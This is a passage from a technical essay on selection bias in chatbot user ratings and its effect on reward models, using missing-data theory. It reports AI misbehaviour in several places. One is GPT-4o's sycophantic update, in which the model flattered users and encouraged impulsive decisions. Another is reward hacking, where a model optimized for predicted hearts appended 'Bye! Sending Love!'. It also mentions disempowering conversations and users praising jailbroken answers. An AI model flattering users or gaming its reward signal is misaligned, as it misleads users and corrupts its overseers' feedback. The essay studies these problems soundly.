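Dropping ties can have a large effect on comparisons. Suppose 100 people compare outputs A and B, and 40 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 67% of the time, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a reward gap of 0.69. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.41. Dropping cases where annotators disagree can have a larger effect. If three annotators each independently prefer A with probability 0.7, they all choose A 34.3% of the time and all choose B 2.7% of the time. Among the unanimous cases,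 A wins 93% and the gap is 2.54, exactly three times the gap of 0.85 implied by one annotator's choices. Dropping weak preferences, such as "slightly better", likewise removes mostly close pairs, so the reward model trains on few of them.

Researchers who work with chatbot logs filter heavily. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took written feedback from real conversations and used an AI model to keep only complaints that should apply to every user with the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan, that is a personal preference, so the model should remove the complaint. It kept 47.9% of the cases. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead estimates how attentive each user was when choosing between two answers and uses that estimate to filter the data.

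Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages. They had an AI model sort the messages into five levels of satisfaction and told it to choose neutral when the evidence was weak. They then excluded nearly all the neutral cases, but relabelled about 12,000 as positive because the user had praised a nearby answer on a similar topic. This in effect fills in missing ratings from neighbouring ones, and it rests on a check of 20 examples, 90% of which fitted the pattern.

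### Songs and products

To find out whether people's opinions affect what they rate, researchers need ratings of things that people would not otherwise have rated. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, collected such ratings from users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, where listeners could rate the current song from one to five. Over three weeks in 2006, 35,786 users each rated ten songs for the study, drawn at random from a fixed set of 1,000. The main analysis covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs from the set on their own.

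Ratings of four and five were many times rarer for the randomly chosen songs than for the ones people had chosen to rate. The change of setting does not seem to explain this, because in the roughly 1,700 cases where a participant had rated the same song both on the radio and in the study, the two ratings agreed well.

The researchers also asked participants how often they rated a song they heard, depending on what they thought of it.

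| Opinion of the song | Rate it "very often" | Rate it infrequently, very infrequently or never |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 78% | 10% |
| Don't like | 64% | 13% |
| Neutral | 37% | 37% |
| Like | 73% | 2% |
| Love | 94% | 1% |

When they asked directly, 65% said that their preferences affected whether they rated a song.

The gap between the two sets of ratings has more than one cause. LaunchCast used listeners' ratings to choose what to play them, so listeners heard more of the music they liked and had more chances to rate it. A log of the songs played could correct for this selection by the software. Marlin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap alone doesn't refute MAR, which might hold in a model with more variables. The survey answers are more direct evidence about the decision to rate, since they concern songs that a listener has already heard, but they are self-reports from people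 who rate a lot.

The number of items people rate also varies widely. *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018) describes a Yahoo dataset from the same study, with 15,400 users and 1,000 songs, in which 97.6% of the possible ratings are missing. The most active user rated about 650 songs and the least active rated 10.

A 2017 study by Hu and colleagues, cited in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026), found that customers with extreme opinions are more likely to review a product than those with moderate ones. This is the same U-shape as in the LaunchCast survey. Chen and colleagues also note that the pattern is reversed in surveys of earnings, where people with the highest and lowest earnings are the least likely to answer.

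A U-shaped response rate can bias a good-or-bad rating even when delighted and angry users are equally likely to respond. Suppose an assistant delights 10% of its users, mildly satisfies 60%, mildly disappoints 20% and angers 10%. If everyone responded, 70% of ratings would be good. If only the delighted and angry users respond, at equal rates, 50% of the logged ratings are good. With only two possible ratings, an analyst can't tell from the log that the users in the middle are missing.

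It is hard to say how far these findings apply to chatbots. LaunchCast listeners had a practical reason to rate the songs they loved or hated, because their ratings changed what they heard next. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-down may see no benefit. Users can also love an answer that is false, whereas a listener can hardly be wrong about loving a song. The music and shopping studies make it plausible that the rating a person would give affects whether they give one, but they do not show how strong this effect is for AI outputs or whether it has the same U-shape.

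### Feedback in chatbot logs

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, or Love Reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI, and users often add them when they say goodbye. A message's topic and its position in the conversation therefore affect R, and a developer can log both.

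Han and colleagues trained a model to predict hearts, and counted every message without one as a negative example. Those messages make up 99.9% of the total and must include many that users were happy with. When the researchers optimized a language model too strongly for high predicted scores, it began to end its answers with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which may well increase the chance of a heart but don't improve the answer.

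People also give feedback in words, for example by pointing out a mistake in their next message. Estimates of how often they do so vary widely. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) found explicit feedback in up to about 30% of the chats in a standard collection. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public set of conversations with GPT models, and found feedback in 18%. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand and marked feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up messages (92%).

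The last two figures come from the same source of conversations. The figures must differ partly because Liu and colleagues count rephrasing a request or asking for clarification as negative feedback. Their conversations were also long, and feedback was more common in later turns. Automatic detection may also explain some of the difference, since GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the conversations they had annotated by hand. Liu and colleagues also annotated 74 conversations from a second collection, LMSYS, but reused ones in which earlier researchers had already found feedback, so those rates can't be used to estimate how common feedback is in chats generally.

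The ratio of praise to complaint also varies between studies. In Peng and colleagues' WildChat sample, 17% of follow-ups were negative and 1% positive. Chatterji and colleagues classified follow-ups to sampled ChatGPT answers as signs of a good interaction, a bad interaction, or unknown. By July 2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. The two studies used different classifiers and different groups of users, and neither ratio measures what the silent users thought. In the WildChat sample, 83% of the answers were good if every neutral user was satisfied, and 1% were good if none was.

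Follow-up messages have their own positivity problem. An answer that ends the conversation has no follow-up, and some conversations end because the user got what they wanted.

The logs provide good evidence that feedback depends on the prompt. Chatterji and colleagues found more than seven good interactions for each bad one in self-expression, which includes chitchat and role play, but only 2.7 in technical help and 1.7 in multimedia. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that had led to positive feedback with 1,000 random ones in each collection, and the prompts that had led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic in both. From reading the examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of these requests were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules.

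*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a similar dependence for copying, which some developers treat as a sign of approval. Users often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question, but they rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even when they enjoyed it. Developers can correct for these differences with features from the log.

A user's rating of a refusal can be misleading even when the developer has it. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complained when the model had rightly declined a sensitive request. They corrected 572 such labels in a dataset of about 186,000. Without this correction, their smaller reward model's accuracy on a test of justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Recovering every missing rating would not solve this problem, because it lies in how ratings reflect quality.

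Less is known about who gives feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% of them had used the thumbs buttons. Of those, 53% said they used the buttons at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The researchers had set out to recruit people who gave feedback, so these figures are not response rates, and they warn that the sample does not represent any wider group. Within the sample, daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the buttons. A log that identifies accounts shows how often someone uses the chatbot, but not their mood or patience.

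The mix of people who rate can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or take over their judgments and decisions. Conversations with these signs became more common in the rated sample over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the same was true of Claude's use in general. They suggest that as the model improved, users may have had fewer plain failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation would make up more of the rated sample even if they had not become more frequent overall.

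*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) goes further and asserts that users respond "far more often" to failures than to delights. It cites a deployed system where the raw ratings put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. The figures are second-hand, and the 83% is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the correction. None of these chatbot studies collected ratings for a random sample of outputs to compare with the self-selected ones, as Marlin and colleagues did for music. The studies show that feedback depends on the topic and give some sign that it depends on the user. Researchers still mostly have to infer whether it depends on quality among similar answers to similar users.

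### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

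On 2 May, OpenAI explained in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift.

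OpenAI's account of this episode concerns what the ratings favour, not who chose to give them, although people sometimes treat it as an example of selection bias. In a missingness graph these are different arrows. If an agreeable tone leads people to rate an answer more highly than it deserves, the arrow runs from the text to Y. Ratings from every user would then still reward flattery, and no correction for missing data would help. If flattered users are also more likely to press the button, there is also a path into R, and correcting for selection would remove that part of the effect. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts includes information that would separate these effects.

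OpenAI's tests before the release were poorly suited to catching either problem. The company had tried the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The thumbs ratings in the test were self-selected in the same way as those in the training data. Patterns of use don't depend on anyone pressing a rating button, but people may also spend more time with an assistant that flatters them.

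In the Claude study, *Who's in Charge?*, conversations flagged as potentially disempowering had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. The share was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the assistant's advice in ways they often came to regret. The researchers conclude that users tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably, at least in the short term. But they could compare only rated conversations. If users absorbed in these conversations gave a thumbs-up when pleased but left without rating when displeased, the share of thumbs-up ratings would be high even if they liked their conversations no more than other users liked theirs.

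## When the decision to rate depends on output quality

Chatbot logs show that topic affects which answers people rate, but not whether people rate good answers more or less often than bad ones within a topic. If quality does affect which answers they rate, adjusting for topic still leaves a bias. The log is then consistent with many different proportions of good answers, and only information from outside the log can narrow the range.

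### Three routes from quality to the rating button

Output quality affects the decision to rate most directly through the user's verdict, as when someone presses thumbs-down because an answer irritated them. In the graph, this is the self-censoring arrow, Y → R, from the verdict to whether the user rates. *Graphical Models for Inference with Missing Data* (Mohan, Pearl and Tian) illustrates it with online shoppers who tend to rate the items they love or loathe.

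Quality can also affect R without going through the verdict. A user whose code works may copy it and close the window, while a user whose code fails stays in the chat, where the rating buttons are. Failed answers then get more ratings, even though nobody rates because of their opinion. The graph is Y ← Q → R, with Q unmeasured. *Causal Graphs for Missing Data* (2021) counts an arrow from an unmeasured variable to an indicator as a sign of MNAR data.

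A trait of the rater can have a similar effect. Strict users are more likely than lenient ones to rate an answer as bad, and if they also give feedback more often, their ratings will be overrepresented in the log. The graph is Y ← strictness → R. Good ratings then go missing more often than bad ones, even though no user is reacting to the quality of a particular answer when deciding whether to rate it.

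These graphs call for different remedies, but the same theorem applies to all of them. *Graphical Models for Recovering Probabilistic and Causal Queries from Missing Data*, by Mohan and Pearl, covers data in which only one variable has gaps, such as a log with one rating per answer. It proves that the joint distribution of that variable and the recorded features is recoverable if and only if the variable and its indicator are neither neighbours nor joined by a path on which every node in between is a collider. If the condition holds, the usual MAR formula recovers the distribution. Two nodes are neighbours if an arrow joins them or if they share an unmeasured cause, which Mohan and Pearl draw as a double-headed arrow. Y and R are neighbours in every one of these graphs, so the joint distribution is unrecoverable in all of them. Mohan and Pearl's later review adds that when Y and R are neighbours,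 even the distribution of Y by itself is unrecoverable.

The clause about colliders matters less here, because a collider can leave the overall share of good answers correct. In the earlier example of follow-up messages, the raw share was correct overall. But among answers with a follow-up, the true share was one third, while the share in the ratings was 47.6%.

### One log, three populations

Pearl and Mohan (2014), in *Recoverability and Testability of Missing data*, use a list of nine values to show why self-censoring prevents recovery. Three are recorded as 1, two as 0, and four are blank. If values go missing only when they are 1, the average of all nine is 7/9. If they go missing only when they are 0, the average is 3/9. (The paper prints 2/9, apparently by mistake, because one of the recorded 1s has become a 0.) The arrow from the value to its indicator allows both patterns, so no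 method can determine which average is right.

Likewise, each row of this table would produce exactly the 400 good ratings, 100 bad ratings and 9,500 blanks in the log of 10,000 answers.

| Which answers users favour | Good answers | Bad answers | Chance of a rating if good | Chance of a rating if bad | True share good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good ones, four to one | 5,000 | 5,000 | 8% | 2% | 50% |
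| Neither | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| Bad ones, four to one | 9,412 | 588 | 4.25% | 17% | 94% |

All the rows fit the graph with Y → R, since an arrow allows an effect of any size, including none. They produce the same log from different shares of good answers, so the share cannot be recovered from the log.

The same numbers prove it for the other graphs. In the graph with hidden quality, suppose every answer is in fact either good or bad and every user's verdict matches. In the graph with the rater's trait, suppose lenient users call everything good, strict users call everything bad, and one group presses the button four times as often as the other. Real users are less extreme, but the graph allows such users, and the proof needs only one pair of models that produce the same observed data but different values for the quantity being estimated.

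Adjusting for prompt type doesn't remove the bias that arises when users rate good and bad answers at different rates. With code and chat separated, the corrected share of good answers was 65%, assuming ratings are missing at random within each type. If users are instead four times as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one within each type, the true share is about 34%. If they are four times as likely to rate a bad one, it is about 88%. The adjustment lowers the middle estimate from 80% to 65% but widens the range around it.

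### How much the selection shifts the estimate

Write p for the true share of good answers, π₁ for the chance that a good answer gets a rating, and π₀ for the chance that a bad one does. The log determines two products:

p × π₁ = 0.04 (good and rated)

(1 − p) × π₀ = 0.01 (bad and rated).

These are two equations with three unknowns, so the developer has to supply something. Dividing the first equation by the second gives

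[p / (1 − p)] × (π₁ / π₀) = 4.

The 4 on the right is the odds of a good rating among the rated answers, 400 to 100. The general form, after taking logarithms, is

log-odds of good among rated answers = log-odds of good among all answers + log(π₁ / π₀).

The log-odds of a good answer among the rated answers are log 4, or 1.39. If users are four times as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one, the last term is also 1.39, so the true log-odds are 0 and the true share of good answers is 50%. If they are four times as likely to rate a bad answer, the last term is −1.39, so the true log-odds are 2.77 and the true share is 94%.

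The identity is a form of Bayes' rule, and it also holds separately for each value of the recorded features. For a reward model trained on good-or-bad ratings, whose reward is a log-odds, selection adds log(π₁ / π₀) to the reward. This bias depends only on the ratio of the propensities, so if redesigning the button doubles everyone's chance of rating, the developer gets twice as many ratings with the same bias.

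*Nonignorable missing data* uses Bayes' rule in the same way for blood pressure. In its example, 12.2% of people have no measurement. A systolic reading of 100 occurs in 1.5% of the people with a measurement, and the example assumes that it would occur in 5.8% of those without one. Someone with a pressure of 100 then had a 65% chance of being measured, compared with 88% for people in general. The 5.8% has to be assumed because nobody measured those people.

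A developer can use the identity to find out how strong the selection must be to overturn a conclusion. If 80% of the ratings are good, the conclusion that most answers are good holds as long as users are less than four times as likely to leave a rating when the answer is good as when it is bad. If they are twice as likely, the true share of good answers is 67%. If they are ten times as likely, it is 29%. People who know the product may find it easier to judge whether a ratio of four is plausible than whether the ratings are missing at random.

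### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the ratio, the log shows only that the true share lies between 4% and 99%. Neither propensity can exceed 1, so p must be at least 0.04 and 1 − p at least 0.01. The share is 4% if all 9,500 unrated answers are bad and 99% if they are all good.

Worst-case bounds, also called Manski bounds, are the lowest and highest averages over all users that fit the observed ratings. Chen and colleagues, in their work on customer ratings, derive them for a scale from 1 to M by searching over every set of response probabilities that fits the data. Setting every missing rating to 1 gives the lower bound and setting every one to M gives the upper bound, so the distance between them is M − 1 times the share of ratings that are missing. If 5% of users rate an assistant on a five-point scale and their average is 4.2, the average over all users could be anywhere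 from 1.16 to 4.96. Chen and colleagues show that the bounds are sharp, meaning they can't be narrowed without further information or assumptions.

Recorded features alone don't narrow the range. Separating code from chat leaves the combined bounds at 4% and 99%. Collecting more answers doesn't narrow the range either, unless users rate a larger proportion of them. Even if users rated half of all answers, the range would be fifty points wide.

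Assuming a direction for the selection helps much more. If bad answers are at least as likely to be rated as good ones, the true share is between 80% and 99%, and the developer can treat the raw figure as a minimum. If good answers are at least as likely to be rated as bad ones, the range is 4% to 80%. But there is too little evidence so far about who rates what to determine the direction for chatbots in general.

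### Why the log cannot settle the matter

The developer cannot use the log to test whether users select by quality. With one rating per answer, any log is consistent with MAR, as the filled-in ratings for code and chat showed earlier. The developer can reject the stronger assumption that ratings are missing completely at random, because users rated 20% of code answers and 1.25% of chat answers, but this difference only shows that the prompt affects R.

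Mohan and Pearl also warn against a test that looks sound but cannot fail. An analyst assumes that Y and R are independent given X, uses this assumption to recover the joint distribution, and then checks whether the independence holds in the recovered distribution. It always holds, because the recovered distribution was constructed using that assumption.

More elaborate models have the same limit. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any MNAR model fitted to a dataset, there is a MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well and generally makes different predictions about the missing values. For the 10,000 answers, the MAR counterpart of the model with 50% good answers is the model with 80%. Measures of fit cannot distinguish the two. The usual practice of holding back some ratings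 and checking a model's predictions against them cannot distinguish them either, because both models predict that 80% of the held-back ratings will be good.

Nabi and colleagues agree that restrictions beyond those in the graph can sometimes restore identification under self-censoring, for instance by using a fully recorded related variable. An automatic grader's score might be such a variable. Collecting several ratings of the same output would also make some assumptions testable.

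An unrecoverable quantity may still be estimated fairly well in practice. Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2023), in *Recoverability and Estimation of Causal Effects Under Typical Multivariable Missingness Mechanisms*, simulated data modelled on an Australian study of teenage cannabis use and later mental health. They used multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with several plausible values predicted from the other variables. The versions best suited to the analysis gave roughly unbiased estimates of the effect of cannabis under most of the ten graphs, including some in which the effect is provably unrecoverable. The main exceptions were graphs in which the outcome affected whether it was itself recorded. This exception may well apply to feedback, where the rating is the outcome and is suspected of self-censoring. However, the simulations tested estimates of one variable's effect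 on another, not estimates of an overall share.

For such cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis that uses outside information. One method, delta adjustment, shifts the filled-in values by a chosen amount and reports how the result changes. With good-or-bad ratings, the developer can do this by trying several values of π₁ / π₀. This gives a range of answers, each labelled with the assumption it depends on.

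### If the full text is in the log, is quality really unobserved?

A developer could object that quality isn't hidden, because a chat log contains the whole prompt and the whole answer, whereas a court file leaves out much of what the judge saw. If an answer's quality is a function of the prompt and answer, then selecting on quality is selecting on recorded data. Once X includes the full text, X determines Q, so conditioning on X blocks the path Y ← Q → R and the ratings are missing at random.

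In the case where half the answers are good and users rate good answers four times as often as bad ones, a developer who could tell good text from bad would see 5,000 good answers with 400 ratings and 5,000 bad ones with 100. Weighting each rating of a good answer by 12.5 and each rating of a bad one by 50 would give the correct share of good answers, 50%. In principle, the developer could find the weights without knowing what makes text good. A flexible model could learn from the log how the chance of a rating varies with the text, and each rating's weight would be the inverse of that chance.

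The logic is correct, and it makes the outlook for AI feedback better than for bail. But it assumes that the text accounts for everything that connects the verdict with the decision to rate, which is often false. Suppose an assistant gives the same script to 1,000 users who made the same request. The script runs on 700 of their computers and fails on the other 300, which have an older version of some library. If 2% of the users for whom it runs press thumbs-up, and 20% of those for whom it fails press thumbs-down, the log has 14 good ratings and 60 bad ones. Only 19% of the ratings are good, although the script worked for 70% of users. Adjusting for text can't correct this figure, because all 1,000 texts are identical.

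The text may also not show what the user wanted. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* gives the example of medical experts, who tend to ask about niche topics and to prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A layperson who asked the same question might dislike the same answer. The paper uses the example to show that different people may judge different kinds of answers. If experts are also more likely than laypeople to give feedback, their expertise becomes a common cause of Y and R, and the text only partly reveals it.

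Logging the text also doesn't remove self-censoring. In the LaunchCast survey, listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, even though the radio service could identify every song they had heard. Two people can disagree about the same song or the same answer, and if the one who dislikes it is more likely to rate it, the arrow Y → R remains even when all the text is logged. The objection therefore rules out hidden quality only when quality is the same for every user. A developer can make it apply to more cases by logging more, such as whether the code ran and which account made the request, but some of the reasons behind a rating are known only to the user.

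### Too many features and too few ratings

Even where the text contains everything relevant, conditioning on it is difficult. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that, in causal studies generally, adding recorded features usually makes it more plausible that nothing important is left out, but also makes it easier to predict who gets the treatment, so that some kinds of people almost never do. If being rated is the treatment, this is the conflict between MAR and positivity.

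D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show how severe the conflict is under strict positivity, which requires every propensity to stay between fixed limits above 0 and below 1. For missing ratings, only the lower limit matters, because answers that users always rate cause no difficulty. The paper proves that as the number of features grows, the two groups' means must become nearly equal on most features, unless the features are so correlated that a few underlying dimensions carry most of the variation.

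Small differences between rated and unrated answers can add up. In a made-up example, users rate 500 of 10,000 answers, and each answer has 100 independent yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a list or an apology. Each feature is present in 60% of rated answers and 50% of unrated ones. A single feature makes little difference to the chance of a rating, which is 5.9% for answers that have it and 4.0% for answers that lack it. But an answer with 50 of the features, which is typical of the unrated ones, has only a 0.7% chance of being rated, and an answer with 40 has a chance of about 1 in 8,400. About 270 of the unrated answers have 40 features or fewer, and almost certainly none of the rated answers do. Any estimate of how users would rate those 270 answers therefore has to come from answers with more of the features.

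Actual text is a more extreme case because most texts occur only once. The estimate then depends on which texts the model treats as similar. The proof that the share is recoverable under MAR doesn't help with this, because it assumes positivity.

One option is to leave out the kinds of answers that users almost never rate and report only on the rest. This changes the question being studied. D'Amour and colleagues also show that if the features predict selection almost perfectly, the analyst has to discard nearly all the answers to keep the propensities within fixed limits.

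De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose another solution for the child-maltreatment hotline. The model learns from call workers' decisions, as well as from recorded outcomes, where the workers consistently agree about a kind of report. This assumes the workers are right when they agree, which the researchers say the data alone cannot confirm. The method would be harder to justify for chatbots, because a call worker who dismisses a report has judged it, while a user who doesn't rate an answer may be content, disappointed or unaware of the button.

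### What a summary of the text leaves out

In practice, developers replace the text with something smaller, such as a list of topics and lengths or the internal features of a language model. According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, these features must capture everything in the text that affects the reward, and every combination of them must have some chance of appearing in the data. The second condition is much weaker than requiring every text to appear, but it can still fail. If questions about work always get formal answers, developers cannot use the data to separate the effect of topic from that of tone.

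For missing ratings, a summary restores positivity but requires a new assumption, that ratings are missing at random given the *summary*, not just given the full text. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues point out that when an analyst uses a summary to predict who gets a treatment, that summary alone must account for the confounding. Suppose two answers have the same length and topic, but one cites a court case that doesn't exist. If users who notice the invented case are more likely to press thumbs-down, the citation affects both Y and R. The log contains the citation but the summary doesn't, so quality is again an unmeasured common cause.

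If the ratings are missing at random given the full text, the summary only has to keep whatever in the text predicts the *rating*, and can discard anything that predicts only the decision to rate. D'Amour and colleagues describe the corresponding result for treatments, where positivity is needed only for a score that captures how the features predict the outcome. An ideal reward model would supply such a score. The developer could then compare rated and unrated answers with equal rewards, and would need some ratings at each reward level but not for each kind of text.

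But the developer has to learn the reward model from the rated answers. If almost nobody rates answers with invented citations, the model may never learn that users dislike them, and would then give them the same reward as sound answers. Positivity would appear to hold because there would be plenty of ratings at that level of reward, even though hardly any would be for answers with invented citations.

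## What selected ratings still show about which output is better

A developer may be able to work out from a log which kind of answer is better, even without being able to recover the share of good answers. Mohan and Pearl note that an odds ratio may be recoverable even when the full distribution is not.

Training a language model depends on comparisons of this kind. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, point out that RLHF uses the difference between two outputs' rewards, not their absolute values. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt therefore doesn't affect training, even if the constant differs between prompts, because the model only chooses among answers to the same prompt.

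### When selection leaves the order intact

Within each kind of answer, selection adds log(π₁/π₀) to the log-odds of a good rating, where π₁ and π₀ are the chances that a good answer and a bad one get rated. If the ratio π₁/π₀ is the same for every kind of answer, selection adds the same constant to every reward, so the differences between rewards stay correct.

Suppose an assistant answers the same coding questions in two styles, short (A) and long (B), and gives 1,000 answers in each. In both styles, users are four times as likely to leave a rating if the answer is good than if it is bad, but they rate long answers twice as often as short ones.

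| Style | Good answers | Bad answers | True odds | Good and rated | Bad and rated | Recorded odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 750 | 250 | 3 to 1 | 60 (8%) | 5 (2%) | 12 to 1 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 1 to 1 | 80 (16%) | 20 (4%) | 4 to 1 |

The odds for A are three times the odds for B in both the true and the recorded columns, so the reward gap is log 3, or 1.10, with or without the selection. Selection does distort the percentages. The true shares of good answers are 75% for A and 50% for B, while the recorded shares are 92% and 80%, so the difference between them shrinks from 25 percentage points to 12.

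Epidemiologists have relied on this property for decades. In a case-control study, researchers recruit most of the people who have a disease and only a small fraction of those who don't, so the study cannot show how common the disease is, but it can still show how an exposure changes the odds of having it. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) extends the idea to missing data. Logistic regression models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a baseline, called the intercept, plus a contribution from each feature. The paper shows that if the outcome alone determines which records are complete, an analysis of those records gets the intercept wrong but still estimates each feature's contribution correctly, given enough data.

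The researchers tested this on records of 15,683 British flight crew. In the full data, crew with at least 5,500 flying hours had roughly double the odds of death of crew with fewer than 400, a log odds ratio of 0.70. The researchers then deleted records 10,000 times under each of several rules. When they deleted about half the survivors and none of the dead, the average estimate of the log odds ratio was 0.72. Under another rule, long flying hours made the dead more likely to stay in the data and survivors less likely, and the average estimate rose to 2.76, an odds ratio of about 16.

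The deletion rule can depend on both the outcome and the exposure without doing harm, as long as the two effects multiply. For feedback, this means that

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = s(X) × t(Y)

for some functions s and t. The table fits this pattern, with s twice as large for long answers and t four times as large for good ones. Bartlett and colleagues write about disease, not AI feedback. The application to reward models, and the examples with styles A and B, are extensions of their theorem rather than published results.

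A missingness graph can establish part of this condition. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010) prove in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* that selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged if the graph separates selection from the exposure given the outcome and the other recorded features, or from the outcome given the exposure and those features. A graph in which only Y has an arrow into R passes this test, even though it makes the share of good answers unrecoverable. If style also has an arrow into R, the graph fails the test. The odds ratio might still be correct, but that depends on whether the effects of Y and style on selection multiply, which the arrows don't show.

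### When selection reverses the order

With short answers, satisfied users may leave without rating, as in the earlier example of code that works. With long answers, dissatisfied users may give up before they reach the rating button at the end. Suppose that as a result, users of A are four times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and users of B are four times as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one. The recorded odds of a good rating to a bad one are then 3 × ¼ = 0.75 to 1 for A and 1 × 4 = 4 to 1 for B. A is the better style, but a reward model trained on these ratings would prefer B.

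Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, give the general formula, which they describe as well known. In the notation for feedback, it is

recorded odds ratio = true odds ratio × (π₁/π₀ for A) / (π₁/π₀ for B).

Here the last factor is ¼ divided by 4, or 1/16, so the recorded odds ratio is 3/16. Much weaker selection would also reverse the order. Since the true odds ratio is 3, the order reverses whenever π₁/π₀ is more than three times as large for B as for A. This happens, for example, if users of A are 1.8 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and users of B are 1.8 times as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one.

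Sometimes a developer can trust the order without knowing these ratios. Suppose that users rate 8% of good answers and 5% of bad ones in style A, and 4% and 1% in style B. Being good adds three percentage points to an answer's chance of being rated in either style, and being in style A adds four. If the true odds ratio is 3, the recorded one is 3 × 1.6 / 4 = 1.2, which is too small but still favours A. Jiang and Ding prove that the recorded odds ratio cannot exceed the true one when style and quality both raise or both lower the chance of selection and their effects add. A developer who could defend those assumptions would know that A's recorded lead was real and probably understated.

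### Ratings with more than two levels

On a longer scale, the order of the two styles can reverse even if selection works the same way for both. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 3, and users are four times as likely to submit a rating when it is a 3 as when it is a 1 or a 2.

| Style | Share of 1s | Share of 2s | Share of 3s | True mean | Recorded mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
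| B | 45% | 0% | 55% | 2.1 | 2.66 |

A has the higher true mean because it never gets a 1. B gets more 3s, and selection gives the 3s four times the weight, so B's recorded mean overtakes A's. Didelez and colleagues explain that with more than two levels, a set of odds ratios describes the association, each comparing one level with a reference level. Selection that depends only on the rating preserves all of these odds ratios, but a mean also depends on how common each level is. Such selection also preserves the order of the means in one special case, when the ratio of A's share to B's share never falls from one level to the next one up. With two levels, the style with the larger share of good ratings always meets this condition, so good-or-bad ratings are safer.

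Collapsing a longer scale into good and bad does not necessarily restore the protection. Suppose answers are excellent, fair or poor, and users who rate give a thumbs-up to the excellent and fair ones. They rate 10% of excellent answers and 2% of the others, whatever the style. If 75% of A's answers are fair and the rest poor, its recorded odds are 3 to 1, which is correct. If half of B's answers are excellent and half poor, its recorded odds are 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. The users' behaviour depends only on quality, but π₁/π₀ is 1 for A and 5 for B, because B's good answers are all excellent and users rate excellent answers more often. This example matches the graph in which unmeasured quality affects both Y and R.

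Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*, studied the same problem in medicine, where a diagnosis of depression is a cut-off on a continuous scale of severity. Using simulations modelled on a British birth cohort, they estimated how a mother's smoking in pregnancy was related to depression in her child. When severity affected whether the child's outcome was recorded, the odds ratio was biased, but only slightly unless the effect was strong. The bias was larger when severity affected selection differently for the children of smokers and non-smokers. In that case, it grew from 7% of the log odds ratio with a fifth of outcomes missing to 34% with four fifths missing. Chatbot logs usually lack an even larger share of ratings, and the LaunchCast survey suggests that strength of feeling can strongly affect whether people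 rate, so the bias in chatbot ratings may not be slight.

### Selection that depends on which output won

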